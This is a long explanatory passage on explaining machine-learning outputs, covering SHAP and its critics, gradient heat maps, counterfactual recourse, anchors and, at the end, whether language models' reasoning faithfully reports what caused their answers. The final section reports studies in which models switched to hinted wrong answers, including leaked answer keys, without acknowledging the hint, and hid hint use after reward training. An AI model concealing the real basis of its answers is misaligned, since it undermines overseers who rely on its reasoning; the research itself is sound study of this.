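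TreeSHAP also needs a rule for missing features. One version uses background cases, as KernelSHAP does. Another follows both branches when the tree splits on a missing feature, and weights each branch by the share of training cases that took it. The two versions can give different scores for the same prediction, so "exact" means only that TreeSHAP adds no sampling error of its own.

### When a score misleads about relevance

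Létoffé, Huang and Marques-Silva, who research formal logic, argue that SHAP has a deeper problem than approximation. *Towards Rigorous Explainability by Feature Attribution* (2026) gives an example with two yes/no features.

| First feature | Second feature | Output |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | −0.5 |
| 0 | 1 | 1.5 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 |

In the last row, the first feature is 1, which makes the output 1 whatever the second feature is. Yet the first feature's Shapley value is 0, and the second's is 0.25.

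The zero comes from two contributions that cancel. The average output over all four rows is 0.75. Adding the first feature before the second raises the expected output from 0.75 to 1, a gain of 0.25. Adding the second feature first raises the expected output to 1.25, and adding the first feature then lowers it to 1, a loss of 0.25.

*Explainability is Not a Game* gives a similar example, in which a college predicts how many extracurricular activities its students take up. The prediction is always one for honours students, and for everyone else it depends on the household and the field of study. For an honours student in the sciences, honours status scores 0 and the field of study scores −0.5. Létoffé and colleagues extend the result to models with continuous inputs and outputs, so it is not limited to yes/no data.

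The critics count a feature as relevant to an output if it belongs to some minimal set of feature values that guarantees that output. By that standard, the scores are plainly misleading. But Shapley values explain how the output came to differ from the average, and for that purpose the zero is correct. The harm comes when a reader takes a zero to mean that the feature doesn't matter, as most people would.

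In the loan model, an input's share depends on whether we explain the score or the decision. Short job history accounts for 10 of the applicant's points but never changes the decision, so by the critics' standard it is irrelevant to the refusal. If we apply the Shapley formula to the decision, counting a refusal as 1 and an acceptance as 0, each of the two main facts gets a share of one half against the all-"no" baseline, and job history gets zero. A lender that has to state its reasons for refusing someone should explain the refusal rather than the score.

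*The Explanation Game* (2025) traces the fault to the expected output, which SHAP feeds into Shapley's formula, and not to the formula itself. The critics keep the formula but replace the expected output with 1 if a set of feature values guarantees the output and 0 if it does not. A feature then scores zero exactly when it is irrelevant. Létoffé and colleagues compared their tool, nuSHAP, with SHAP on eleven datasets, using 50 test cases for each tabular dataset and 20 for images of handwritten digits. They scored the overlap between the two tools' top five features from 0 to 1, giving the most weight to the highest ranks. The mean overlap ranged from 0 on the digits to 0.84 on a small dataset of iris flowers.

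They describe this as "essentially no correlation", which is an overstatement, since three of the datasets had a mean overlap of at least half. The comparison cannot show that SHAP was wrong, because the two tools measure different things. Raskutti, Sankaran and Ye (2026) warn against this kind of benchmark in *Null importance*. They distinguish several meanings of "irrelevant", including that the model ignores a feature, that the feature adds nothing to predictive accuracy, and that changing it would have no effect in the world. They argue that a comparison between methods is fair only if both target the same meaning. For complex models, nuSHAP's guarantee covers only the sample of cases it checks.

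Létoffé and colleagues quote a published defence of SHAP based on the original paper's more than 34,000 citations by May 2025 and on SHAP's contributions to discoveries reported in leading journals. They reply that popularity does not establish rigour. That is fair, but the discoveries are some evidence for SHAP if researchers confirmed them by other means. In a conference talk in July 2026, Marques-Silva (*Rigorous Explainability by Feature Attribution*, 2026) went further and called rigorous explanation with SHAP or LIME "a myth".

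A more practical objection to the repair is that it can be hard to compute. *Shapley Revisited* (2025) accepts that the critique casts doubt on SHAP's guarantees, but notes that deciding whether a feature is relevant is NP-hard even for very simple classes of classifier. So no score that respects relevance in the critics' sense can be computed quickly in every case. Marques-Silva's own survey of progress up to 2022 lists exact logical explanations as practical for random forests and boosted trees but not for neural networks.

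Bhattacharjee and colleagues independently reached a related result. Scientists often average the size of a feature's SHAP values over a whole dataset and drop the features with low averages. The researchers built a model whose inputs all lie on a ring. Its first feature has a SHAP value of exactly zero at every point on the ring, although the output clearly depends on that feature. This happens because SHAP also runs the model on invented combinations of feature values off the ring, and the outputs there can cancel the real dependence.

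Their remedy is to compute the scores on such combinations too. They prove that if a feature's SHAP value is zero on every combination of the values each feature takes separately, the model doesn't depend on that feature there and a user can safely drop it. The two-feature example above fits this result, since its first feature scores 0 for the last row but 0.5 for the row above. In practice, the user shuffles each column of the data independently before running KernelSHAP. A small average score is then good evidence that the feature matters little, even if KernelSHAP approximates the true values badly.

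Conversely, *MinShap* (2026) shows that a feature can score above zero even if it adds no information once the other features are known. This finding concerns Shapley values that measure how much each feature helps to predict an outcome across a dataset. A high score is therefore a poor reason to keep collecting a piece of data.

### Gradients and integrated gradients

Neural networks allow a shortcut because their outputs change smoothly enough for software to compute slopes. The gradient gives, for each input, how fast the output would change if that input alone rose slightly. A single backward pass through the network computes the slopes for all the inputs, even the 150,000 or so numbers in a small colour photograph. The method requires access to the network's internals.

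To compute the gradient for the loan model, we can let each fact take any value between 0 and 1, so that H might stand for the degree of indebtedness. The slopes are 20 + 20M for high debt, 30 + 20H for the missed payment and 10 for job history. For the applicant, all three facts are 1, so the gradient is 40, 50, 10. Each slope equals the effect of removing that fact alone, because the loan formula is a straight line in each fact when the others are held fixed. In a network whose output curves, a slope would describe only the effect of very small changes.

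The gradient can also be zero for an input that mattered. Suppose the lender's system caps every score at 60. The applicant's score is at the cap, and no small change to any fact would lower it, so the gradient is zero for all three facts. Raskutti and colleagues class a zero gradient at one point as the weakest of three kinds of irrelevance to a model. It does not show that the feature has no effect on the model's output near that point, let alone everywhere.

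Integrated gradients, a method from 2017, addresses this by adding up slopes along the way from a baseline to the actual input. For an input x and a baseline x′, the score of feature i is

IGᵢ = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × ∫₀¹ ∂f/∂xᵢ (x′ + α(x − x′)) dα.

As α goes from 0 to 1, x′ + α(x − x′) moves in a straight line from the baseline to the actual input. The integral is the average slope along that line, which software approximates with a few dozen or a few hundred steps. In the loan model, all three facts equal α along the line from the all-"no" baseline. The slopes 20 + 20α and 30 + 20α average 30 and 40, and job history's slope is always 10. The scores are therefore 30, 40 and 10, which add up to the full 80 points.

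With the cap at 60, integrated gradients would give the three inputs about 18, 25 and 7, which sum to the 50 points between the baseline and the cap. The plain gradient gives zero for all three.

Integrated gradients agree with the Shapley values here because the loan formula is a straight line in each fact when the others are held fixed. The two methods agree for any such formula with yes/no inputs and an all-"no" baseline, but they can differ for other formulas. If the formula contained 20H²M instead of 20HM, all eight applicants in the loan table would keep their scores, because 0² = 0 and 1² = 1. The Shapley values would stay at 30 for high debt and 40 for the missed payment, but integrated gradients would give 33.3 and 36.7. The difference comes entirely from how the model behaves when high debt is between 0 and 1, which is not true of any applicant.

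The user must again choose a baseline, and image researchers often use a black picture. The factor (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) is then zero for every black pixel in the image being explained, so those pixels always score zero, even if the network recognises a penguin by its black back.

### Heat maps: SmoothGrad and Grad-CAM

For an image, software usually displays gradients as a heat map, also called a saliency map, in which brighter pixels have larger gradients. When the map shows the plain gradient, the bright pixels tend to be scattered like grain in a photograph, which makes it hard to see what the network responded to.

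SmoothGrad makes many copies of the image, adds random noise to each, computes the gradient for every copy and averages the results. Averaging largely cancels slopes that change direction from one pixel value to the next and keeps those that persist. The loan formula's slopes vary in a straight line, so averaging over balanced noise gives 40, 50, 10 again. On a network with sharp bends, the result depends on how much noise the user adds. *On Spectral Properties of Gradient-Based Explanation Methods*, an earlier study led by Mehrpanah, found that this setting can lead to inconsistent explanations and proposed a way to set a standard amount of noise.

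Grad-CAM produces a coarser map. A convolutional network, the standard design for images until recently, slides small pattern detectors across the image. Its last convolutional layer outputs a stack of small grids, each recording where one learned pattern appears. Grad-CAM computes the gradient of the chosen category's score with respect to each grid and averages it over the grid's positions to get that grid's weight. It then adds the weighted grids together, sets negative values to zero and enlarges the result to cover the image. In a common network such as ResNet50, the grid is 7 by 7, so each cell corresponds to a patch 32 pixels wide in an ordinary 224-pixel image. The result is a smooth patch of colour over a dog, for example, which is easy to read but cannot show whether the network used the ears or the collar.

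Guided backpropagation instead cleans up the map by discarding negative values at each layer as it works backwards. Its maps are crisp and follow the outlines of objects.

### Do the maps depend on the model?

A crisp saliency map looks plausible but isn't necessarily faithful to the model. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues, 2018) proposed two tests of whether a map changes when the model does, a minimum condition for faithfulness. The first replaced a trained network's weights with random ones, either all at once, cumulatively from the output layer down, or in a single layer at a time. The second compared the maps of a properly trained network with those of a network trained on shuffled labels, which it could only memorise.

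Several popular methods did badly. According to *Gradient based Feature Attribution in Explainable AI* (2024), guided backpropagation and its combination with Grad-CAM produced maps that were largely independent of the model's weights and training data. *Is Task-Agnostic Explainable AI a Myth?* (2023) reports that, of the methods tested, only the plain gradient and Grad-CAM fully passed. For an image of a handwritten zero, most methods produced much the same zero-shaped map whether the network had been trained on the correct labels or random ones. A developer who used such a map to look for faults would see a sensible picture even if the network was faulty.

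Measuring the similarity of two maps was difficult. Adebayo and colleagues used a correlation of pixel ranks and two measures of visual structure. In some cases, a measure distinguished the trained network's map from the random network's even though the two looked almost identical.

Later work weakened the verdict on particular methods. In a picture of one object on a plain background, nearly all the contrast is at the object, so even a random network's map will highlight it. The maps of a trained and a random network may therefore look alike because of the picture. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) controlled for this by using images with several objects and training different networks to label different ones, such as the digit or the shape. The maps then highlighted the object that determined the label and looked different from those of a random network. Both the plain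 gradient and guided backpropagation passed, so these tests gave no reason to prefer one to the other.

The study still supports the principle that a map is useless for explaining a model if it doesn't depend on that model. Researchers can rule out a method that fails on well-designed images, but passing shows only that the map depends on the model in some way. Methods that pass can still give conflicting explanations of the same image.

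### How much smoothing removes

Mehrpanah, Gamba and colleagues (2025), in *On the Complexity-Faithfulness Trade-off of Gradient-Based Explanations*, asked whether the grain in plain gradient maps is really noise. Most image networks are built from ReLU units, which leave positive values unchanged and set negative ones to zero. Each unit's output bends sharply at zero, so a network of many such units can change its output abruptly when a few pixels change. If these bends cause the grain, a grainy map is an accurate picture of a jagged model, and a method that smooths the map in effect explains a smoother surrogate model that nobody has specified.

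To measure graininess, the researchers treated the map as a mixture of waves, from broad ones that span the image to fine ones that alternate between neighbouring pixels. They defined the expected frequency as

EF = ∫ ω S(ω) dω,

where ω is the frequency and S(ω) is the share of the map's energy at that frequency. A lower value means a smoother and simpler map. Before measuring, they converted pixel values to ranks, so that the overall brightness of a map would not count.

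The explanation gap measures the loss of faithfulness. Its definition is the squared difference between the gradient of the model f and that of the implied surrogate f̃, added up over the data:

G = ∫ ‖∇f(x) − ∇f̃(x)‖² dx.

Since the surrogate is usually implicit, nobody can compute this directly. The researchers argue that smoothing mostly removes high frequencies, so they use the absolute difference in expected frequency between the plain gradient and the method's map as a stand-in. This gap is zero for the plain gradient by definition.

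They also built a smoother kind of network by replacing each ReLU with SoftPlus, a function that has a gentle curve where ReLU has a sharp bend. They trained both kinds on Imagenette, a set of photographs in ten categories. The table gives averages over 1,000 images, multiplied by 10,000. DeepLIFT and layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) are two other methods that pass scores backwards through the network, each with its own rules.

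| Method | ReLU network: frequency | ReLU network: gap | Smoother network: frequency | Smoother network: gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain gradient | 0.390 | 0 | 0.202 | 0 |
| SmoothGrad | 0.286 | 0.104 | 0.196 | 0.005 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.396 | 0.007 | 0.205 | 0.003 |
| Guided backpropagation | 0.300 | 0.090 | 0.202 | 0 |
| DeepLIFT | 0.394 | 0.005 | 0.204 | 0.002 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.293 | 0.097 | 0.177 | 0.025 |
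| LRP | 0.394 | 0.005 | undefined | undefined |

In the ReLU network, the three methods that noticeably smoothed the map also had by far the largest gaps. SmoothGrad reduced the expected frequency by 27% and Grad-CAM by 25%. Integrated gradients left the map about as grainy as before. In the smoother network, the plain gradient's frequency was 48% lower than in the ReLU network, with no gap, and the other methods had little left to smooth.

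Mehrpanah and colleagues repeated the measurement on two ready-made networks trained on ImageNet, a much larger collection of photographs. The networks were ResNet50 and a vision transformer, a newer design that divides the image into patches and relates them to one another.

| Method | ResNet50: frequency | ResNet50: gap | Vision transformer: frequency | Vision transformer: gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
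| Plain gradient | 0.263 | 0 | 0.222 | 0 |
| SmoothGrad | 0.247 | 0.017 | 0.221 | 0.001 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.253 | 0.010 | 0.221 | 0.001 |
| Guided backpropagation | 0.294 | 0.031 | 0.222 | 0 |
| DeepLIFT | 0.254 | 0.009 | 0.224 | 0.003 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.133 | 0.130 | 0.181 | 0.041 |
| LRP | 0.282 | 0.019 | undefined | undefined |

Grad-CAM had the largest gap on both networks, and on ResNet50 it lowered the expected frequency by about half. SmoothGrad lowered it by only 6% there, so the size of its effect in the small network does not carry over. Guided backpropagation made the ResNet50 map grainier and still had the second-largest gap, so a method can lose faithfulness by this measure without gaining simplicity.

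Making a network smoother can also make it less accurate. To compare networks at equal accuracy, the researchers stopped training each Imagenette network when it reached 60%, a low bar for ten categories. When they removed that limit and trained for about 200 passes through the data, the smoother networks reached lower accuracy than the sharper ones. The user gets a simple map that is faithful to the network, but the network predicts less well. This option is also open only to someone who can still train the model, so an organisation that has to explain an existing network would have to replace it.

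The explanation gap is a narrow measure of faithfulness. It compares only the graininess of two maps, so a map with the right amount of grain would have a gap of zero even if it highlighted the wrong object. It also treats the plain gradient as correct, although the capped loan score shows that a gradient can be zero for facts that decided the outcome. The figures are best read as the amount of fine detail that a method removes or adds.

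For that reason, the small gaps on the vision transformer do not show that its maps are reliable. In *LibraGrad*, Mehri, Soleymani Baghshah and Pilehvar (2025) found that gradients flow unevenly through transformers, so the scores do not add up to the output the way they do in convolutional networks. Their correction prunes and rescales some backward paths without changing the network's predictions.

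## Explaining by changes, rules and similar cases

Attributions divide an output among the features, but a person who receives a bad decision often wants to know what would have changed it. A counterfactual explanation describes a small change to the input that would change the model's output. *Monetizing Explainable AI* (2023) notes that counterfactuals explain a decision, while feature-importance methods explain a score. In the loan model, short job history adds 10 points to the applicant's score of 90, but the lender would still decline the loan at 80.

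### The nearest change that reverses a decision

Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017), in *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box*, give the example of a borrower with an income of £30,000 who would have received the loan with an income of £45,000. To find such a change, they look for the input x′ that solves

min over x′, max over λ: λ (f(x′) − y′)² + d(x, x′).

Here x is the actual input, f is the model and y′ is the desired output. The first term measures how far the model's output for x′ is from y′, and d is the distance between x and x′. The software raises λ step by step until the output is close enough to y′. Unlike neural network training, which adjusts the weights to fit fixed data, this search adjusts the input and leaves the weights fixed.

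The choice of distance has a large effect on the answer. Wachter and colleagues trained a small network to predict law students' first-year grades from their race, earlier grade average and entrance exam score. They then asked what would have given each of five students an average prediction. With plain squared distance, some answers set race, recorded as 0 or 1, to values such as 0.3 or −0.4. When the researchers allowed only 0 or 1, one answer raised a student's grade average from 2.7 to 8.4, because a grade point counted as no bigger a change than an exam point. They recommend dividing each change by the feature's usual spread:

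d(x, x′) = Σₖ |xₖ − x′ₖ| / MADₖ.

MADₖ, the median absolute deviation, is the median distance of feature k's values from their median. Adding up absolute rather than squared changes also favours changing only a few features, which keeps the explanation short. With this distance, the three white students each needed only a different exam score, while the two black students also needed a different race. Changing race is useless as advice, but the result shows an auditor that the predictions depended on race.

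The loan model can also produce impossible values. A payment is either missed or not, but if each fact can take any value between 0 and 1, the nearest change that brings the applicant down to the cut-off is to remove 60% of the missed payment, which gives 40 + 50 × 0.4 = 60.

### Two true answers to one refusal

If each fact can only be true or false, there are two ways to reverse the refusal by changing just one fact. The applicant would have scored 40 without the missed payment and 50 without the high debt, and the lender would have accepted them in either case.

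Each answer leaves out the other fact and how the two reinforce each other, which can harm the applicant. If the missed payment is an error in the lender's records, an applicant told only about the debt has no reason to check those records, and may spend years paying off a loan when a correction would have been enough. If the missed payment is real, an applicant told only about that may conclude that nothing can be done, although clearing the debt would work.

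The distance formula may choose between the two answers for reasons that have nothing to do with the applicant. Counting changed facts gives a tie. Dividing each change by the median absolute deviation doesn't work for a fact that fewer than half of people share, because the deviation is zero. *Robust to Which Model Change?* (Kostrzewa and Zięba, 2026) divides by the standard deviation in that case. If half of all applicants have high debt and one in ten has missed a payment, the standard deviations are 0.5 and 0.3, so clearing the debt is a change of 2 and removing the missed payment is a change of 3.3. The applicant would hear about the debt only because missed payments are rarer among other people.

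Whoever chooses the answer also influences what the applicant does next. König, Fokkema and colleagues (2025) point out in *Performative Validity of Recourse Explanations* that a model's owner could use such advice to steer applicants towards the institution's goals. For instance, a lender that sells debt-consolidation loans would have a reason to mention the debt. Wachter and colleagues suggest giving several counterfactuals. Two are enough for this applicant, but a model with dozens of features may produce more than anyone would read, so somebody must again decide which to show.

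### Changes a person can make

Researchers call counterfactuals intended as advice "algorithmic recourse". Budde, Majumdar and colleagues (2026) list four conditions for it in *From Universal to Individualized Actionability*: the change must reverse the decision, involve little effort, consist of actions the person can take and lead to a realistic profile. The last two require some knowledge of how features affect each other. Advice to raise both salary and savings, for example, leaves out the fact that a higher salary tends to raise savings anyway.

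These demands can leave some people with no advice. Budde and colleagues used artificial loan data modelled on German credit records and limited how many of four features (income, savings, loan duration and loan amount) each simulated applicant could change. An exact search had to return a realistic profile, meaning one at least as common in the data as the applicant's own. A faster method, a trained neural network, could return less realistic profiles in order to succeed more often.

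| Features the applicant can change | Exact search: realistic plan that works | Fast method: plan that works | Fast method: realistic plan |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 95.9% | 99.9% | 88.6% |
| 3 | 79.6% | 99.5% | 68.9% |
| 2 | 53.9% | 99.1% | 48.1% |
| 1 | 22.0% | 83.6% | 25.8% |

The fast method's success rate can include unrealistic plans. On records of real loan applicants, the rate fell from 88% to 75% when the researchers restricted which features each person could change. They chose these features at random because they had no representative data on real preferences. The table therefore shows how quickly people run out of options when they can change fewer features, but not how many real applicants are in that position.

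People also disagree about which changes are easy. Tominaga, Yamashita and Kurashima (2024), in *Reassessing Evaluation Functions in Algorithmic Recourse*, tested 362 people and found that their willingness to accept advice did not correlate with how far it was from their current situation. Choudhury, Leicht and colleagues (2025), in *Designing User-Centric Metrics for Evaluation of Counterfactual Explanations*, ran a pilot with 20 people, who in 64% of cases chose the nearest change over one that the researchers had weighted by their own guesses about difficulty.

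In the main study, 41 people compared pairs of suggestions for 25 imagined loan refusals, and the researchers used their choices to estimate how hard each person found each kind of change. In a second session, participants chose suggestions weighted by these estimates over the nearest ones 80% of the time. They also had firm limits, and one said that raising their income by more than 20% would mean changing jobs. Rounding the figures made no difference to participants' choices.

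This is good evidence that a single distance formula doesn't suit everyone, although the researchers recruited partly through student mailing lists and tested only loans. It shows little about what people can do, because nobody had to carry out the advice. *An Actionability Assessment Tool for Explainable AI* (2024) has the same limitation. Its questionnaire measures whether advice seems actionable, but the study did not check whether people could act on it.

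### Whether the advice still works after retraining

Paying off a debt takes months or years, and the lender may retrain its model in the meantime. Kostrzewa and Zięba tested how often counterfactuals remain valid after such changes. They trained five neural networks on each of four datasets, covering breast cancer, diabetes, wine quality and home-equity credit, and generated counterfactuals for up to 250 unfavourable predictions per network. They then made 200 versions of each network, some with different training data or a different random starting point, others with a different design, and some with only small random changes to the weights.

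The table compares four kinds of counterfactual, one of them at two settings. The nearest real case is the closest favourable case in the training data. APΔS looks for a counterfactual that remains valid under small random changes to the network's weights. RobX moves the counterfactual towards a training case around which the model's output is steady.

| Method | Still valid, all four datasets | Still valid, home credit | Distance, home credit |
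|---|---|---|---|
| Wachter and colleagues' method | 52–68% | 52% | 0.435 |
| Nearest real case | 82–95% | 83% | 0.858 |
| APΔS | 59–96% | 95% | 0.363 |
| RobX, balanced setting | 99.9–100% | 100% | 0.959 |
| RobX, strict setting | 100% | 100% | 1.367 |

Even the kinds of change that altered the networks most affected only about 5% of predictions on ordinary test cases, but a third to a half of the standard counterfactuals failed. The search for these counterfactuals stops just past the decision boundary, where a small shift in the boundary can invalidate them. RobX avoids this problem, but its counterfactuals require people to change two to three times as much. With APΔS, only 11% of counterfactuals on the breast-cancer data remained valid after retraining from a new random start, although on the home credit data the method seems to make counterfactuals more durable without requiring larger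 changes.

Suppose the lender in the loan model lowers its cut-off from 60 to 45. An applicant who cleared the debt scores 50 and is refused again, although removing the missed payment would still have worked. Changing both facts gives a score of 20, which is safely below the cut-off but requires two changes instead of one.

The benchmark did not cover which features people can change or how long the changes take. *Time Can Invalidate Algorithmic Recourse* (De Toni, Teso and colleagues, 2024) adds that advice can fail even if the model stays the same, because inflation and other trends alter people's circumstances while they are following it. In the paper's simulations, methods designed to be robust failed more often as the trend grew stronger.

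The advice may itself cause the model to change. *From What Ifs to Insights* (2025) explains that counterfactual explanations concern the model's prediction, not the real outcome. König and colleagues imagine a company that screens software engineers and finds that good candidates are active on GitHub, a site for sharing code. If rejected candidates follow advice to be more active, some will use tools that post automatically. Activity then stops indicating skill, and a retrained model will ignore it. Earning a degree in software engineering should remain useful, because it makes candidates better engineers.

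König and colleagues tested this idea with a simulation based on college admissions data. When a third of the retraining data came from people who had followed standard counterfactual advice, the acceptance rate for those people dropped by nearly 80%. The rate held steady for people whose advice targeted only causes of success. The researchers had deliberately made the superficial change easier, so the simulation shows that such a drop is possible, but not that it is typical. They recommend advising only changes that improve a person's real qualifications, which requires the lender or college to know what those are.

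### Rules that are enough for the outcome

An explanation can also state which facts were enough to produce the outcome, instead of describing a change. An anchor is a rule of this kind, such as "high debt and a missed payment". *MAnchors* (2025) defines two measures of an anchor's quality. Precision is the share of cases satisfying the rule that get the same output as the case being explained, and coverage is the share of all cases that satisfy the rule. These are the figures for the refused applicant, calculated over the eight equally weighted cases.

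| Rule | Coverage | Precision |
|---|---|---|
| High debt | 4 of 8 | 50% |
| Missed payment | 4 of 8 | 50% |
| Short job history | 4 of 8 | 25% |
| High debt and a missed payment | 2 of 8 | 100% |
| All three facts | 1 of 8 | 100% |

*Nothing Else Matters* (2016), an early paper on anchors, builds the rule one condition at a time. At each step it samples cases and adds the condition that raises precision most, until precision is high enough. Here it would stop at two conditions, since adding job history would halve the coverage without any gain.

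Precision depends on which cases people sample. If 49 of every 50 applicants with a missed payment also have high debt, "missed payment" alone has a precision of 98%. That passes the default threshold of 95% in *Generating Global and Local Explanations for Tree-Ensemble Learning Methods* (2024), so the method would choose the shorter rule. That rule would omit debt and be wrong about the fiftieth applicant, whom the lender accepts.

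A sufficient reason is stricter, because it must hold for every possible input within a stated range. In the loan model, high debt and a missed payment are a sufficient reason for refusal because together they make the score 80 + 10S, which is at least 80 whatever the job history. Sufficient reasons are closely related to counterfactuals. For every set of changes that reverses the decision, a sufficient reason must include at least one of the changed facts, since otherwise the decision could be reversed while the reason still held. Removing either the high debt or the missed payment reverses the refusal, so the reason must include both.

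### What a proof costs

Proofs are often practical for tree ensembles. *Generating Global and Local Explanations for Tree-Ensemble Learning Methods* compared anchors with sufficient reasons from a logic-based tool. The anchors all exceeded the 95% precision threshold, while the sufficient reasons almost always had 100% precision.

Neural networks are much harder. A standard method tries to free each feature in turn, using a solver to check whether the output could then change. *Space Explanations of Neural Network Classification* (2025) notes that this takes one query per feature, so enlarging an image from 10 by 10 to 50 by 50 pixels raises the number of queries from 100 to 2,500. *FAME* (Boumazouza, Elsaleh and colleagues, 2026) cuts the time by calculating cautious bounds on the network's output and freeing many pixels at once. The paper compares this method with VERIX+, a leading method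 that uses an exact solver, on small networks that recognise handwritten digits or traffic signs.

| Network | VERIX+: time per image | VERIX+: features in the reason | FAME: time per image | FAME: features in the reason |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits, fully connected | 13.9 s | 280 | 8.8 s | 225 |
| Digits, convolutional | 56.7 s | 160 | 5.6 s | 122 |
| Traffic signs, fully connected | 56.2 s | 313 | 5.3 s | 333 |
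| Traffic signs, convolutional | 185.0 s | 338 | 7.4 s | 322 |

Both methods prove that their reasons are sufficient. VERIX+ also guarantees that no single feature can be dropped from its reason, but that reason may not be the shortest, because one decision can have several such reasons of different lengths. Which one the software finds depends on the order in which it tests the features.

The guarantees also covered only slight changes in each pixel, up to 0.05 for digits and 0.01 for traffic signs, and a list of more than 100 pixels is not simple. Boumazouza and colleagues produced proofs for a small residual network that classifies tiny colour photographs, and they believe these are the first for that type of network. These networks are far smaller than current language models.

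Sampling is faster but often misses exceptions. When *Explaining, Fast and Slow* (2025) checked rules from Anchors and a similar shortcut method on neural networks, at most 25% were truly sufficient. A rule that holds 95% of the time may be good enough for an applicant who needs a rough reason, but it would be a mistake to present it as a guarantee.

### Similar cases

Another way to explain an output is to show other cases, most simply the past cases that share the most facts with the current one. In the loan model, three cases differ from the refused applicant in only one fact, and the lender accepts two of them. Showing the applicant all three would make the refusal look like a mistake, because counting shared facts ignores how much each one affects the model's output. For neural networks, developers can instead measure similarity by the network's internal values. This is closer to how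 the model groups cases, but the reader may not be able to see what the cases have in common.

The nearest real case with the opposite outcome can serve as a counterfactual, so the explanation can't describe an impossible person. In Kostrzewa and Zięba's benchmark, such cases were more likely than standard counterfactuals to stay valid after the model was retrained, though on the home credit data they were about twice as far from the original case. They also expose someone else's data, and that person may differ from the applicant in many ways that don't affect the decision.

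Prototypes give a global explanation by using typical cases to represent whole groups. A prototype can be chosen by taking the case with the smallest total distance to the others in its group. Among the six accepted loan cases, this is a person with neither high debt nor a missed payment. Every declined case has both. Prototypes describe the middle of each group, but a refused applicant needs to know about the boundary between the groups. An applicant who compared the two prototypes would see which facts matter but would probably conclude that both problems must be removed, when removing one is enough.

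Influential training cases show where a model's behaviour came from. A case is influential if training without it would have noticeably changed the output. Suppose a lender estimates an applicant's risk of default from ten past borrowers who had high debt and a missed payment. Seven of them defaulted, so the estimate is 70%. Without one of the defaulters it would be 6 out of 9, or 67%, and without one of those who repaid it would be 7 out of 9, or 78%. If the lender declines anyone above 68%, leaving out any one of the seven defaulters would have reversed the decision, so any of the seven could equally well be called the cause of the refusal.

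Retraining a large model once for every training case would take too long, so developers estimate each case's effect from gradients, using a statistical technique called influence functions. The estimates are good for simple models but less reliable for deep networks. They can help developers find mislabelled records, but they do not show which facts in a training case mattered. Computing them requires access to the training data and the model's internals.

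## Explaining the outputs of language models

The methods described so far explain a single output, such as a score or a refusal, but a language model produces a long series of outputs. It writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and each token depends on all the text before it, including the model's own. Suppose a lender has a language model read a 1,000-word loan file and write a 300-word assessment. Scoring every word of the file for every word of the assessment gives 300,000 attributions, and scoring the assessment's own earlier words adds about 45,000. Hardly any of these would interest the applicant, and many concern grammar. Even the word that matters most, "decline", may follow almost automatically from the sentence before it, in which case most of its attribution goes to the model's own text and little to the file.

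Single words are also poor units to remove. Without "not", the sentence "The applicant has not missed a payment" means the opposite.

To make attribution usable, developers score whole sentences or paragraphs of the input and treat the entire answer as one output. A common measure of that output is the log-probability of the answer y given the input x:

log p(y | x) = Σₜ log p(yₜ | x, y₁, …, yₜ₋₁).

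One way to explain why a language model refused a loan is to score each sentence in the applicant's file by its effect on the probability of the refusal. The software adds up the log probabilities of the tokens in the refusal, removes sentences from the file at random, records how far the total falls, and fits a linear surrogate as LIME does. A file of 50 sentences then gets 50 scores, which can direct a reader to the sentence about a missed payment. But the total depends on the exact wording, so the same refusal in other words counts as a different output. Generating new answers and comparing their meanings avoids this problem, but it takes more computation and requires a way to measure similarity of meaning. Unlike an explanation in words, sentence scores also can't express how the model combined the sentences, for instance whether the missed payment counted for more because of the applicant's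 debt.

### The model's own account

The easiest verbal explanation to obtain is the model's own. A user can ask for a reason after the answer, or read the chain of thought, the reasoning that many models now write before they answer. A chain of thought is not strictly post-hoc, because the answer may depend on it, but people read it as an explanation and researchers check it in much the same way as a post-hoc one. Both kinds require only the conversation, not access to the model's internals.

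A model's true reasons for an answer are unknown, so researchers test its explanations by introducing a reason they know about. They ask a question, then ask it again with a hint that points to a wrong answer. If the model switches to the hinted answer, the hint caused the switch, and a faithful explanation should mention it. Turpin and colleagues introduced this kind of test in 2023 and found that suggested answers and similar biases in the prompt changed models' answers, while the models' written reasoning gave other reasons.

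*Reasoning models don't always say what they think* (Chen et al., Anthropic, 2025) applied the test to models trained to reason at length. When a hint changed the answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in its reasoning 25% of the time, and DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese open-weight model, did so 39% of the time. The reasoning that left out the hint was longer, so length is not evidence that reasoning is complete. When training rewarded models for exploiting hints, they used the hints more but mentioned them less than 2% of the time.

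*Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) repeated the test on 12 open-weight models with 498 multiple-choice questions. A hint changed the answer in 10,276 cases. Two systems judged whether the reasoning in those cases acknowledged the hint. One was a language model, Claude Sonnet 4, which judged whether the answer depended on the hint. The other searched for keywords such as "professor", counted any match as an acknowledgement, and passed only the remaining cases to a panel of three language models.

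| Hint towards a wrong answer | Acknowledged, according to Claude | Acknowledged, according to keywords and panel |
|---|---|---|
| "You chose this answer before" | 35.5% | 68.6% |
| "A Stanford professor believes this" | 53.9% | 97.3% |
| Answer key in the question's metadata | 69.9% | 60.4% |
| "The automated grader expects this" | 77.7% | 80.6% |
| Answer key obtained without authorisation | 79.4% | 88.4% |
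| All five | 69.7% | 82.6% |

The professor hint ranks second from the bottom with one judge and first with the other. Much of the difference probably comes from reasoning that mentions the professor in passing and then argues for the answer on other grounds. With Claude as the judge, faithfulness rates ranged from 39.7% to 89.9% across models, and a model's size predicted its rate poorly. DeepSeek-R1 scored 74.8%, nearly twice Chen and colleagues' figure, but this doesn't show that the model improved. Young's hints were more explicit, the judge's criterion was broader, and the supplier may have updated the model.

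A lender's customer usually sees only the final answer, which often leaves out the hint. By a rough keyword count, 87.5% of the reasoning texts mentioned the hint, compared with 28.6% of the answers. For OpenAI's open-weight model GPT-OSS-120B, the figures were 93% and zero. Young interprets this as suppression, but the models may simply have been following the prompt, which told them to select exactly one answer and did not ask them to justify it.

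### When the cue comes from an email

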